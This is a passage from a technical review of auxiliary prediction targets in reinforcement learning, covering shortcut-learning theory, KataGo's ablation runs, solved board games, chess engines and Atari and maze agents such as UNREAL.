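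The other way needs no gap in the data. Early gradient steps push the cue's weight up in proportion to 2p − 1, as calculated above. As the errors shrink, so do the gradients that would correct this weight. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the cue's influence relative to the reliable features falls only as 1/ln t, where t is training time, so halving it means squaring the training time. The decline is even slower when the correlation is stronger. They also tested this on neural networks by duplicating the training examples whose cue matched the label until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The networks came to rely more on the cue, even though the duplicates added no new combinations.

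The scale of a feature matters too, because a feature with larger values needs less weight for the same effect. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs. One input equalled the label. Another was a cue that matched the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and the rest were noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40% on data where the cue matched the label only 10% of the time. It had relied on the cue for most training examples and used the noise inputs to memorize the exceptions. They prove that this can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples.

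An ownership target might shift this balance by making the region features larger, but neither paper tests that. Puli and colleagues instead propose changing the main loss. Their loss penalizes margins both above and below a threshold, which pushes the model towards the same margin on every example. In their linear task, a classifier with equal margins must ignore the cue. On the nine-region board, no weighted sum of the regions has equal margins, so the network would first have to compute the majority.

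### Which value functions the features can express

Theorists of reinforcement learning have mostly studied which features a trunk needs in order to express value functions, and less often whether a head uses the right ones. Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, treat the trunk as a map from a state x to a list of features φ(x), and the head as a list of weights θ:

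V̂(x) = φ(x)·θ

If the only goal is to fit one value function, a single feature equal to that value is a perfect solution, with θ = 1. Bellemare and colleagues consider this unsatisfactory, because such a feature may be useless for anything else. They look instead for the features that minimize the worst error over the value functions of all policies:

min over φ of max over π of ‖V̂^π − V^π‖²

The worst case provably occurs at one of a finite set of "adversarial value functions". Each is the value function of a policy chosen to make the value high in some states and low in others. There can be up to 2ⁿ of them for n states, and finding even one is computationally intractable in general.

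Averaging over a chosen set of targets instead of using the worst case makes the problem solvable, and training with auxiliary targets does roughly this. The best d features then span the first d principal components of the targets, the d directions that together account for the most variation among them.

For the nine-region board, the result and the nine owners make ten equally weighted targets. Their principal components have strengths 1 + 3r ≈ 1.82, 1 (eight times) and 1 − 3r ≈ 0.18, so nine features capture 98% of the variation. One of these features blends the result with the number of regions held, and the other eight describe which regions those are. With the result as the only target, a single feature is enough, and the trunk does not have to represent any region separately.

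None of these components contains the cue, because none of the ten targets depends on it once the regions are given. This does not prove that ownership targets remove cues, because the theory allows φ to be any function and counts errors equally in every state, including states that never occur in training. These assumptions remove any advantage a cue might have from being easy to compute and usually right.

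Bellemare and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world with four rooms and 104 states, training networks with 16 features each. When the target was the value of one policy, most features resembled that value function or its negative, and roughly measured the distance to the goal. Training on the values of a thousand random policies gave even worse features, because almost all such policies avoid the goal. A thousand adversarial value functions gave features that reflected the rooms and the paths between them, so the choice of targets mattered more than their number. Agents learned much better policies from these features than from the single-value features, which remained poor even when the network had more of them. The team computed the adversarial value functions using a separate table entry for every state, which would be impossible in Go.

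### The value functions met during training

Most policies are irrelevant to an agent that is improving. Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value-Improvement Path*, therefore ask for features that fit only the sequence of value functions an agent passes through as its policy gets better. If the features can approximate each of them with an error of at most ε, the eventual gap between the agent's value function and the optimal one is at most:

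2γε / (1 − γ)²

The discount factor γ makes this guarantee loose. With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 19,800ε, so it is more useful as a reason to care about the whole sequence than as a prediction of performance.

Self-play produces a similar sequence of value functions, since each new network plays different games. A trunk that has specialized in captured stones must learn new features as play improves, while one that represents the ownership of each region can fit the later value functions mainly by changing the weights in the value head. Ownership targets would therefore help even if they didn't make the final value function more robust.

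Dabney and colleagues compared several auxiliary targets on 57 Atari video games. They saved each network every 2 million frames and measured how well a new linear head on its features could fit the agent's value functions from up to 30 million frames earlier or later. Features trained to predict the values of past policies, or mixtures of them, gave the best fits to future value functions. Agents trained this way also scored best, with roughly double the mean and median scores of the agent without auxiliary targets. Each result averaged only three runs per game.

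Dabney and colleagues also tested an auxiliary target that used the value of randomly generated rewards, each under the policy that would maximize it. This target did worse overall but was the best choice in some games where rewards are hard to find. They note that when a network has few features, adding targets forces it to trade accuracy on one target against accuracy on another.

### Features that form along the way

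How a network learns a target also affects which features it learns. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) describes learning as a continuous process and solves for its path. An agent that trains on finished games moves its estimates straight towards the true values. With temporal-difference learning, the estimates come to reflect how states lead to one another, even if there is no reward. KataGo's result target comes from finished games, while its short-term targets use later evaluations and so partly resemble temporal-difference targets.

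For features shared by many heads, Lyle and Rowland derive what each type of auxiliary target produces. They assume infinitely many heads whose weights are random and stay fixed while the features learn. If all the heads predict the same value function and there is no reward, the features shrink towards zero. If each head predicts the value of a different random reward, they instead approach:

(I − γP)⁻¹ Z

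Here I is the identity matrix, P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the current policy, and Z is a random matrix with the same pattern of correlations as the rewards. The features become value functions for random mixtures of those rewards. The rewards therefore determine which distinctions between states the features emphasize.

Ownership fits this description if the owner of a point is treated as a reward given at the end of the game. The expected owner is then the value function of that reward, and adding these values over the board gives the expected score before komi. But the result depends on the heads' weights being fixed, and KataGo trains them. When Lyle and Rowland let the weights change in a small grid world, a feature first resembled a smooth pattern across the rooms, as predicted, but later became irregular.

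They then added random rewards to an Atari agent. The agent did well in games with sparse rewards, notably *Montezuma's Revenge*, and also improved in several games with frequent rewards, though training was unstable in one of them. They leave open what happens with targets that are not value functions, which would include KataGo's prediction of the opponent's reply.

### A guarantee in one direction

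An auxiliary target can guarantee that the features preserve certain distinctions. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a network that compresses each observation into a short code and predicts the code of the next observation. The network also predicts an auxiliary target, and the proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and both predictions are perfect. Under these assumptions, two observations must get different codes if their auxiliary values differ, either now or after some sequence of actions taken from both.

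They checked the theorem on images containing zero to eight objects, where each action added or removed one object. The auxiliary target was a reward of 1 for one count and 0 for all others. Although the reward had only two values, the codes formed nine clusters, one per count. With the reward target alone, the codes separated the counts only coarsely, and with next-code prediction alone, they all collapsed together.

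Even with this guarantee, the network may also keep distinctions that neither prediction needs. Yu and colleagues sometimes saw compact clusters spread into large blobs during training, and their published plots show the clusters at their tightest. Similarly, perfect ownership predictions would require KataGo's trunk to distinguish positions with different expected owners, but the trunk could also represent the number of captured stones.

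### Auxiliary information as input or output

Xie, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *In-N-Out*, address robustness directly. They consider extra information z that is cheap to obtain for every example, such as climate data for a satellite image. A model can receive z as an additional input, or learn to predict it as an additional output. In their theoretical setting, everything is linear:

w = Bx

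z = Aw + Cu

y = θ_w·w + θ_u·u + ε

The input x has d dimensions, but the target y depends on x only through a smaller set of k features, w. Unobserved factors u, which x does not reveal, affect both y and z, and ε is noise. In a new setting, the distributions of x and u may change, but the equations stay the same.

Given enough examples, using z as an input lowers the error in the original setting whenever u affects y, because the model can infer u from x and z together. But it can raise the error in a new setting. The model estimates its weight on z from finite data, so the weight is slightly wrong. If u varies much more in the new setting, so does z, and the slightly wrong weight causes larger errors in the predictions. Xie and colleagues show that for any number of training examples, there is a new setting where this model does worse on average than one that ignores z.

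Using z as an output takes two steps. The model first learns k features of x that predict z, from unlimited examples without labels for y. It then keeps those features and learns only how to combine them to predict y. Xie and colleagues prove that this model's expected error in a new setting is never higher than that of a model trained without z, no matter how the distributions of x and u change.

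This procedure can discard a cue. A model that predicts y directly from x estimates d weights, and chance correlations in its training data give some weight to inputs that don't matter. Learning to predict z first identifies the k features that do matter, and the prediction of y then uses only those. Even when the setting doesn't change, this reduces the expected error from estimating the weights from proportional to d/n to proportional to k/n, where n is the number of labelled examples. If a score depended on 361 points only through nine regional totals, that error would fall by a factor of about 40.

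KataGo's training lacks the parts of the procedure that remove the cue. Its trunk has far more features than the minimum, and the result loss trains it at the same time as the ownership loss, so a cue that helps predict the result can stay. The theorem also applies only when y is a linear function of the right features, which is true of a score but not of a win.

The full In-N-Out method uses z as both an input and an output. A model that takes z as an input labels additional examples from the original setting. A second model, already trained to predict z, then trains on the real and added labels and does not take z as an input. In the linear setting, Xie and colleagues prove that this improves on using z only as an output if the noise ε is small enough.

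They tested the methods on three datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model predicted gender, with seven attributes such as beards and makeup as auxiliary information. It trained on people without hats and faced people with hats in the new setting. The cropland task used satellite images of three US states for training and two others as the new setting, with vegetation measurements and location as auxiliary information. The land-cover task trained outside Africa and tested in Africa, using climate data. The accuracies, in percent, are averages over five trials:

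| Task and setting | No auxiliary information | As input | As output | In-N-Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, original | 90.5 | 92.4 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| CelebA, new | 72.6 | 77.4 | 77.7 | 79.4 |
| Cropland, original | 94.5 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 95.5 |
| Cropland, new | 90.3 | 84.2 | 91.6 | 91.9 |
| Land cover, original | 75.9 | 76.6 | 72.5 | 77.4 |
| Land cover, new | 58.3 | 54.8 | 61.0 | 61.5 |

On both satellite tasks, auxiliary inputs raised accuracy in the original setting but lowered it in the new one, which is consistent with the theory. Auxiliary outputs improved accuracy in all three new settings, though the gains on the satellite tasks were only 1.3 and 2.7 points, and the 90% intervals for land cover slightly overlap. Predicting climate data also lowered accuracy by 3.4 points in the original land-cover setting, so an auxiliary target can increase robustness while making ordinary performance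 worse.

The choice of auxiliary information also mattered. For cropland, giving the model location coordinates along with the vegetation data produced the best accuracy in the original states. Without the coordinates, the model lost that gain but did 1.5 points better in the new states than a model with no auxiliary information.

In another land-cover test, Xie and colleagues varied which examples the model used when learning to predict the climate data, keeping the number of examples equal. The model reached 57.7% accuracy in Africa with examples from the original setting alone, and 59.3% with examples from Africa alone. They conclude that the auxiliary data must cover the new setting, although the uncertainty ranges overlap and the cropland task showed no significant difference. KataGo's ownership labels cover only its own self-play games, so they resemble the original-setting condition,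 which brought no improvement.

### Choosing a target and its weight

No general theorem predicts which auxiliary targets will help. Echchahed and Castro list this lack of guarantees among the main weaknesses of auxiliary targets, along with the difficulty of defining a good target and the need to tune its weight. They also describe typical failures: a network that has to reconstruct its whole observation may use its features to encode irrelevant detail, especially if the important objects fill only a small part of the image, and a network that only predicts its own future features can succeed trivially by giving every state the same features.

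Targets can also cancel each other out. In Lyle and Rowland's analysis, predicting the values of several policies shapes the features in the same way as predicting the value of their average policy, so the extra variety is lost. In theory, starting the heads for different policies with perpendicular weight vectors avoids this. KataGo's heads do not fit the assumptions closely enough for the analysis to show whether KataGo's targets interfere with each other.

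The most exact account of the weight comes from Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*. They train one network to imitate another that has the same structure and produces a main and an auxiliary output from shared features. Both sets of labels contain random noise. The auxiliary loss does not change the best solution, but it affects how closely training settles around it. If the main loss has a weight of 1 and the auxiliary loss a weight of β, the remaining error in a linear network is:

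error = error without the auxiliary target × (1 − ρ² β(1 − β) / (1 + β))

The correlation ρ measures how similarly the two outputs weight the shared features. The best β is √2 − 1 (about 0.41) for any ρ, and it reduces the error by at most 17%. At β = 1 the benefit disappears, and above that the auxiliary target makes the main prediction worse. A second noisy label helps average out the noise in the first, but a larger total loss also makes each training step larger and makes the network fluctuate more.

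If the score is the sum of nine regional margins, predicting one margin has a correlation of 1/3 with predicting the score. By this formula, adding that margin as an auxiliary target would reduce the error by at most 2%. Milanesio and colleagues find that several auxiliary targets help more than one does, and that a target with less noise should get more weight. Some of their networks got stuck without an auxiliary target but reached the right solution with one, a benefit the formula doesn't include.

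The formula does not transfer directly to KataGo because it assumes squared error and independent noise in the two labels. In Go, a late blunder that kills a group can reverse both the result and the ownership of the group's points, so the second label averages out less of the noise. The model also contains no misleading cue, so its smaller error means that predictions are more accurate under unchanged conditions but does not show that they are more robust.

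## Training runs with and without extra targets in board games

Wu used ablations to measure how much the extra targets improve KataGo, retraining the program from scratch with one component removed each time. Theory doesn't predict the size of the improvement, and these runs are still the main evidence on auxiliary targets in self-play.

### KataGo's ablation runs

Each run lasted about two days, with all other settings unchanged. Wu compared the runs after equal amounts of self-play computation, equivalent to 2.5 billion evaluations by a network of 20 blocks and 256 channels. He used this unit because larger networks need more computation per position. He then took networks from different stages of every run, including the full system's, and had them play each other on 19×19 boards. He paired two networks more often when the winner was hard to predict, because lopsided games give little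 information about relative strength. The ratings are based on about 147,000 games.

| Component removed | Elo | Points below full system | Training factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full system) | 1329 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ownership and score targets | 1139 | 190 | 1.65 |
| Global pooling | 1153 | 176 | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs and optimizations | 1168 | 161 | 1.55 |
| Randomized search size | 1242 | 87 | 1.37 |
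| Opponent-move target | 1255 | 74 | 1.30 |
| Forced visits and policy target pruning | 1276 | 53 | 1.25 |

The full system would win about 75% of its games against the network trained without ownership and score targets and about 60% against the one trained without the opponent-move target.

The training factor compares how much training two runs took to reach the same rating. The run without ownership and score targets ended at 1139. The full system reached that rating after about 1.5 billion evaluations, which is the reduced run's training divided by the factor of 1.65. The factor does not measure how long the reduced run would have needed to reach 1329.

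The full system gained its last 190 Elo points in the final 40% of the run, so it was still improving quickly when Wu made the comparison. During such rapid improvement, even a moderate delay produces a large Elo gap, which could narrow once the full system's progress slows. Wu suspects that some components would instead have become more valuable with longer training. The opponent-move target made little difference early on and more later, and he expects its relative value to keep growing after the two-day mark. The ownership and score targets were still helping at the end, when the networks played at roughly the level of human professionals, so their benefit is not limited to helping a new network learn what territory is.

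Randomized search size addresses the shortage of game results by producing more games, instead of getting more feedback from each one as ownership targets do. KataGo searched with 600 visits on a random quarter of turns and 100 on the rest, and recorded only the positions searched with 600. This averages 225 visits per turn, so the same computation produces about 2.7 times as many games as 600 visits on every turn would. The value head gets more results, and the recorded policy targets still come from deep searches. Wu also tried five fixed search sizes from 100 to 600 visits, and the randomized version beat all of them. For the fixed 600-visit run, he doubled the amount of past data used in training because an informal test without that change overfitted badly.

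The Go-specific inputs encode how many liberties each group has, which stones an opponent can capture in a ladder and which areas are provably safe. Removing them, together with two small shortcuts for ending games, did almost as much harm as removing the ownership and score targets. Global pooling changes the trunk so that the features at each point can depend on averages and maxima over the whole board. The last row covers a change to the search, in which KataGo forces a minimum number of visits to moves it would otherwise neglect, then removes the surplus visits from the policy target.

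### A factor of 9 and a factor of 50

Multiplying the six training factors gives about 9.1. The two rows for auxiliary targets contribute 1.65 × 1.30, or about 2.1.

The multiplication assumes that each component saves the same proportion of training whether the others are present or absent. Wu reports no run with all six removed, so the assumption is untested. Ownership targets and smaller searches both relieve the shortage of game results, so each may help less when the other is present. Removing them one at a time would then understate their joint effect, making the estimate of 9.1 too low. If some components work only in combination, the estimate would be too high.

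The better-known figure of 50 comes from a comparison with ELF OpenGo. KataGo overtook ELF's final network after about 1.4 GPU-years of computation, while ELF had used roughly 74. In a match at 1,600 visits per move, KataGo won 239 of 400 games. Wu also estimated both programs' self-play computation in network evaluations, which again gave a factor of about 50. He inferred ELF's total from the average length of its published games and its 1,600 visits per move, subtracting 20% for positions it could look up, and he calls the metric crude.

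The table doesn't account for the remaining factor of about 5.5. Wu thinks 9.1 is an underestimate because several components were still becoming more effective when the short runs ended, and he attributes some of the rest to differences in infrastructure and implementation. The table also excludes anything that all of his runs shared, such as starting with a small network and enlarging it later, or using fewer visits per move than ELF.

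The headline figure depends heavily on the program chosen for comparison. Against Leela Zero, Wu estimates that computation fell by a factor of about 10, based on very rough estimates of what each program used. The best available estimate of the benefit of auxiliary targets is the factor of 2.1 from the ablation table, since neither comparison between programs measures that benefit.

### Limits of the KataGo comparison

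Wu reports one run for each removed target. The networks played many games, so their ratings are precise, but a single run doesn't show how much the results would vary if he trained them again. Random variation is unlikely to explain a gap of 190 points, but it could easily reorder the three largest factors, which lie between 1.55 and 1.65. Wu describes all the factors as approximate.

The 190 points combine the effects of the ownership and score targets, and part of the drop may come from the search, which no longer had a score prediction. The targets might have helped more with better loss weights.

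Two days is also only about a tenth of the main run's 19 days. The ablations show that the targets help a network reach professional strength sooner, but not whether a network without them would eventually catch up.

The ratings come only from games between KataGo networks trained in nearly the same way. If all the networks misjudge the same kind of position, the error favors neither side on average and does not affect the ratings.

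### Short-term values on stored games

The evidence for KataGo's later targets is weaker. For the short-term values, it is the late-2022 test on KataGo's methods page that compared the older loss weights with equal weights. The two networks, one for each weighting, trained from scratch on the same stored self-play games, and the page plots how well each predicted final results early in training.

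Both networks had short-term targets. According to the page, the experiment had no control trained only on final results, and it does not isolate the effect of the overall loss weight, which was about 18% higher in the equal-weighted network. The plot does not measure playing strength, and because the games were fixed in advance, a better network could not generate better training data.

There is no separate figure for the effect of the softened policy target, which KataGo introduced together with a new trunk design and a new way of normalizing the network. According to KataGo's methods page, the three changes together produced a network nearly as strong per evaluation as an older one that took about twice as much compute to run.

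KataGo 1.9.0, released in June 2021, was the first version whose search used the head that predicts errors in the short-term value. It also adjusted how widely it searched according to how much the evaluations varied. Together, the two changes made it about 75 Elo stronger than the previous release, or about 50 if the previous release had used its best search setting. This gain comes from using the prediction during play, and would be possible even if training the extra head had not improved the trunk.

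### Connect Four and Chomp, where the right answer is known

In Go, a rating shows only that one network beats another. Small solved games allow a stricter test because a solver can check whether each move was optimal. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) used two such games.

In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four of their own wins. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. Every Chomp position is either won or lost for the player to move, and an optimal move from a won position leaves the opponent in a lost one.

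Kong and colleagues trained a standard AlphaZero program and a version with one additional loss term:

L = L_policy + L_value + λ L_aux

The extra term is the cross-entropy between the network's move probabilities and a target that spreads almost all its weight evenly over the moves the solver labels optimal. It applies to the ordinary policy head rather than a new one. The value targets and the search procedure stayed the same. For Chomp they also tested a version that received the three most recent board positions as input instead of one. They trained each method three times, using 10 rounds of 700 self-play games for Chomp and 20 such rounds for Connect Four.

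They then used the solver to check 60 complete games per method and a small set of positions reached by random moves. The percentages include only moves for which the solver defines a best choice.

| Game | Method | Optimal moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Optimal moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10 | AlphaZero | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| | With recent positions | 48.3% | 0 of 60 | 6 of 34 |
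| | With solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11 | AlphaZero | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| | With recent positions | 46.3% | 0 of 60 | 10 of 35 |
| | With solver's moves | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | AlphaZero | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| | With solver's moves | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |

The solver's moves greatly improved play in Chomp and helped moderately in Connect Four. In Connect Four, the program's average number of correct moves before its first mistake rose from 0.9 to 5.3, but it still never completed a game without a mistake, and its longest run of correct moves stayed at about 17. Adding recent positions to the input didn't help in Chomp.

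In example games on 9×9 and 10×10 Chomp boards, standard AlphaZero played an optimal move whenever one existed. The first player can win on a square board by taking the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then mirroring every move the opponent makes. The example games follow this pattern exactly. Mirroring no longer works on a board one column wider, and there AlphaZero's first move was usually a mistake.

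The 10×11 results are a small example of strength that depends on familiar positions. The program with solver supervision made no mistakes in 60 full games, but it chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that perfect play from the start keeps the program away from positions it handles badly. However, the sample is small, and on the 9×10 board the program made mistakes in 26 full games and none in the random positions.

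The study also suggests how unreliable game results can be as labels. Kong and colleagues counted positions that were lost for the player to move, according to the solver, but that the player won because the opponent made a mistake. If such a position enters the training data, its value label is wrong. In Connect Four this happened in 14.4% of lost positions for standard AlphaZero and 17.4% with the solver's moves. In 9×10 Chomp the share rose from 3.1% to 14.0%, while in 10×11 Chomp it fell from 4.3% to zero. Better moves overall did not consistently make the results more accurate labels. These counts come from the evaluation games, so the shares in the training data may differ.

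Ownership, score and future-move targets are taken from the self-play games themselves, so if both sides misjudge a position, the targets can repeat the mistake, whereas a solver would correct it. The solver's moves also train the policy head directly, so they can improve play without changing the features available to the value head. The study therefore suggests that AlphaZero's usual training signal can be too weak for it to learn perfect play, but it does not estimate what a target like ownership would add.

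Kong and colleagues also note that they evaluated only the last network from each run and did not vary the weight λ or the amount of search. They caution against generalizing beyond these two games.

### Chess programs use such targets without isolating them

Chess programs have adopted several similar targets. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, gained a head that predicts how many moves remain in the game (Haque et al., 2021). In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a program with a similar head and another that predicts the search's move distribution on the following turn. After 2.5 days of training on eight GPUs, it reached a rating of 3,251 at 100,000 visits per move, on a scale set by matches against Stockfish.

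That rating is for the whole system, and Braun states that the two heads have not been tested in a long, matched self-play ablation. He set other auxiliary targets aside while trying to diagnose several training problems at once, and stresses that no controlled test had found those targets harmful.

Braun also tried a version of KataGo's randomized search size in chess, with 600 visits on a quarter of moves and 150 on the rest. The 150-visit searches used 43% of the search effort without producing main policy targets, and he dropped the idea. Chess games are shorter than Go games and their results are often clearer, so extra game results are less useful in chess. Auxiliary targets meant to compensate for scarce results could be less useful there too. Chess also has no close counterpart to Go's ownership target, because chess games are decided by checkmate, not by a total over the squares.

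In another experiment, Braun added a head that predicted how closely searches of different sizes would match a very deep search, and used it to decide how much to search each position. With about the same average amount of search, the move distributions came closer to those of the deep search. Yet the programs trained on them were roughly 60 to 100 Elo weaker than comparable ones. One explanation he offers is that many positions received only a shallow search, which mostly returned what the network already predicted. Because better predictions can accompany slower learning, there is reason for caution about KataGo's short-term value comparison, which measured only prediction loss.

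Work on Leela's networks has tested parts of the design other than the auxiliary targets. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained chess networks on stored self-play games to predict a softened policy target, short-term values and the network's own value error. They justify these targets by citing the results in Go. Their one ablation compared three networks with 6 million parameters that differed only in how they represented relations between squares, and found differences of up to 1.8 percentage points in move prediction. The same design could also test the auxiliary targets.

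*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the network that has only policy and value heads, without the extra targets. Choosing moves without search, its 191-million-parameter network rated 2374 ± 37, compared with 2347 ± 10 for the largest network of Monroe and Chalmers, which had 243 million parameters. Both ratings use the same reference program. The comparison indicates that a network can reach this level without the extra targets when it has a large stock of games from a strong program. It cannot show that the targets contributed nothing, because the networks also differ in how they represent squares and in their training games. Self-play from scratch is a harder setting, since the early games are poor and each one takes computation to generate.

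### Equal training or equal strength

The evidence that extra targets speed up training is good in one setting, self-play Go up to professional level. There, ownership and score targets together saved a substantial amount of training, and the opponent-move target probably saved some as well. None of these projects measured how much either would save in chess.

None of the comparisons shows which features a value function relies on. Suppose a network misjudges a rare shape that decides one game in 200, and loses every such game. Its win rate against an otherwise equal opponent without the flaw falls from 50% to 49.75%, a drop of less than 2 Elo points. An extra target could remove or introduce this flaw without visibly changing a 190-point gap.

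Comparing the networks at equal strength would reveal more about what their value functions rely on, but Wu's paper contains no such comparison. KataGo's full system had a rating of about 1139 after 1.5 billion evaluations, and the run without ownership and score targets had the same rating after 2.5 billion. A test could give both networks, at these points, positions where an easy cue, such as the number of captured stones, points to the wrong winner, and compare their value predictions without search. If the full system made smaller errors, the targets would have changed what its value function relies on as well as how fast it learned. The reduced network would have had more training, so extra training could not explain the full system's smaller errors.

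## Training runs in video games, navigation and robot control

Most reinforcement-learning agents can't take labels from a finished board, as Go programs can. A video game supplies images and an occasional reward, so designers have to choose other quantities for the network to predict. They have tried many more kinds of target than Go programmers have, with results ranging from tenfold speedups to lower scores.

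### Pixel control, reward prediction and value replay

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, added three auxiliary losses to a standard agent and called the result UNREAL. Its trunk passes each video frame through convolutional layers and then a recurrent layer, which carries information from earlier frames. The policy and value heads learn from the agent's latest 20 steps. The auxiliary losses are computed on samples from a store of its last 2,000 steps.

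For pixel control, the agent divides the central part of the image into a grid of 20 by 20 cells. Each cell pays an imaginary reward equal to the average change in its pixels since the previous frame. A head then estimates, for every action and every cell, how much change the agent could cause if it tried from then on to change that cell as much as possible. In a game with 17 actions, this makes 6,800 estimates per frame. The loss for cell c compares the current estimate Q with the imaginary rewards of the next n steps plus the best estimate after them:

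L_c = ( Σ_{k=1..n} γ^k r_{t+k} + γ^n max_{a'} Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) )²

The agent never acts on these estimates. They only train the trunk to represent what the agent can influence.

The reward-prediction head takes three consecutive frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Rewards are rare, so half of its training examples are taken from just before a reward. A value function trained on such a skewed sample would be wrong, but this head serves only to shape the convolutional layers.

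Value replay trains the ordinary value head again on stored steps. It gives the trunk more practice on the main target and adds no new quantity to predict. The full loss is:

L = L_base + λ_VR L_VR + λ_PC Σ_c L_c + λ_RP L_RP

Reward prediction and value replay have a weight of 1. For pixel control, Jaderberg and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 0.1 in three-dimensional games and from 0.0001 to 0.01 in Atari games, which differ greatly in how much their pixels change.

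UNREAL played 13 levels of Labyrinth, a three-dimensional game world in which the agent collects fruit, finds its way through mazes or plays laser tag. Its mean score was 87% of an expert human's, compared with 54% for the base agent, and its median was 92%, compared with 45%. On average, UNREAL needed a tenth of the steps to reach the base agent's best score. Each of the three losses alone improved the base agent, and combining them improved it further. The scores come from the best three of many hyperparameter settings, so they describe well-tuned agents.

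On 57 Atari games, UNREAL's mean score was 880% of the human score but its median was 250%, so a few games account for much of the mean. Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*, call UNREAL's improvement on Atari marginal. Jaderberg and colleagues describe UNREAL as more robust, meaning less sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. They did not test whether its value function stays accurate when conditions change.

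Jaderberg and colleagues compared pixel control with two simpler targets in three mazes. Predicting the immediate change in the pixels helped less than learning to control it. Reconstructing the current image sped up early learning but left the agent with lower final scores than it reached without any auxiliary target. They suspect that reconstruction made the network use its features to represent irrelevant parts of the image, since rewarding objects are rarely in view.

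UNREAL is now mainly of historical interest. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces how later agents moved from predicting pixels and rewards to predicting their own future features. On DeepMind Lab, the public version of Labyrinth, newer prediction targets had outperformed pixel control by 2021. By 2023, an agent that learns a predictive model of its whole environment had outperformed older large-scale agents there with a tenth of their data.

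### Depth as a target and depth as an input

In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained agents to predict the distance to visible surfaces, which has an obvious use in navigation. The agents had to find a goal in a maze, then return to it repeatedly from new starting points until time ran out. The network predicted distances from the colour image at 64 points, arranged in 4 rows of 16, by assigning each point to one of eight distance bands. The game engine supplied the correct distances.

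Another agent received the depth map as an additional input. It did worse than the agent that predicted distance bands, and even worse than an agent with a weaker version of the target, which predicted each distance as a number. The agent with depth as an input had the exact distances whenever it acted, while the others had to infer them from colour. If the benefit came from the information alone, the input should have worked at least as well. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore takes the result as evidence that auxiliary targets provide a benefit beyond the information they contain. A plausible reason is that the agent still has to learn from rare rewards how to use an additional input, while a target corrects the trunk at 64 points in every frame.

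In the satellite tasks of Xie and colleagues, auxiliary inputs did worse than auxiliary outputs only in new regions, but in this experiment the input did worse in the training environment. The comparison here was a side experiment, and the main comparison was between different targets. The following table gives the area under each agent's learning curve, which is larger if the agent learns faster or ends with a higher score. Each entry averages the best five of 64 runs.

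| Maze | No target | Reward prediction | Depth, from image layers | Depth, from recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-shaped, goal moves | 143.3 | 128.2 | 196.7 | 203.5 |
| Small, fixed goal | 60.1 | 86.9 | 103.2 | 104.3 |
| Large, fixed goal | 59.9 | 100.6 | 153.1 | 157.6 |
| Small, goal moves | 45.5 | 54.4 | 57.6 | 71.1 |
| Large, goal moves | 37.0 | 68.3 | 66.0 | 82.1 |

Depth prediction helped in all five mazes, and reward prediction helped in four. Some of the difference may come from reward clipping, which made a goal worth no more than an apple. The agents in the first two columns trained with clipped rewards, while the depth agents trained without clipping.

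Mirowski and colleagues also argue that the depth target does more than speed up training. In the large maze with a moving goal, a plain agent scored 57 after 120 million frames and 90 after 240 million, while the depth agent scored 103 after only 120 million. However, the depth agent also had a second recurrent layer and extra inputs such as its own velocity. Its lead shrank from 46 points to 24 as training continued, so the plain agent might have caught up with more training.

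They then trained a linear classifier to predict the agent's position from the features in the recurrent layer. After 120 million frames in the large maze with a moving goal, the classifier was right 72.4% of the time for the depth agent and 33.4% for the plain one. In the I-shaped maze, it was right 62.3% of the time for the depth agent and 87.8% for the plain one, although the depth agent still scored higher in the maze. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the maze's symmetry makes exact position unnecessary, since opposite arms require the same turns. An auxiliary target can therefore improve play while making a seemingly important feature harder to read from the recurrent layer.

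### General value functions

Pixel control and reward prediction are both close relatives of the value function. A general value function predicts the discounted sum of any signal c, not only the reward:

v(s) = E[ Σ_{k≥0} ( Π_{j=1..k} γ(S_{t+j}) ) c(S_{t+k+1}) | S_t = s, policy π ]

To define a general value function, a designer chooses the signal to predict, the policy π the agent is assumed to follow, and the continuation function γ, which sets how far ahead the prediction extends. If γ is constant, the horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The ordinary value function uses the reward as its signal and the agent's own policy as π. Reward prediction uses the same signal but sets γ to zero, so it covers only the next step. Pixel control uses the change in one cell as its signal and a policy that maximizes that change as π. KataGo's ownership target is also a general value function, with the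 owner of a point as its signal.

### How far ahead to predict

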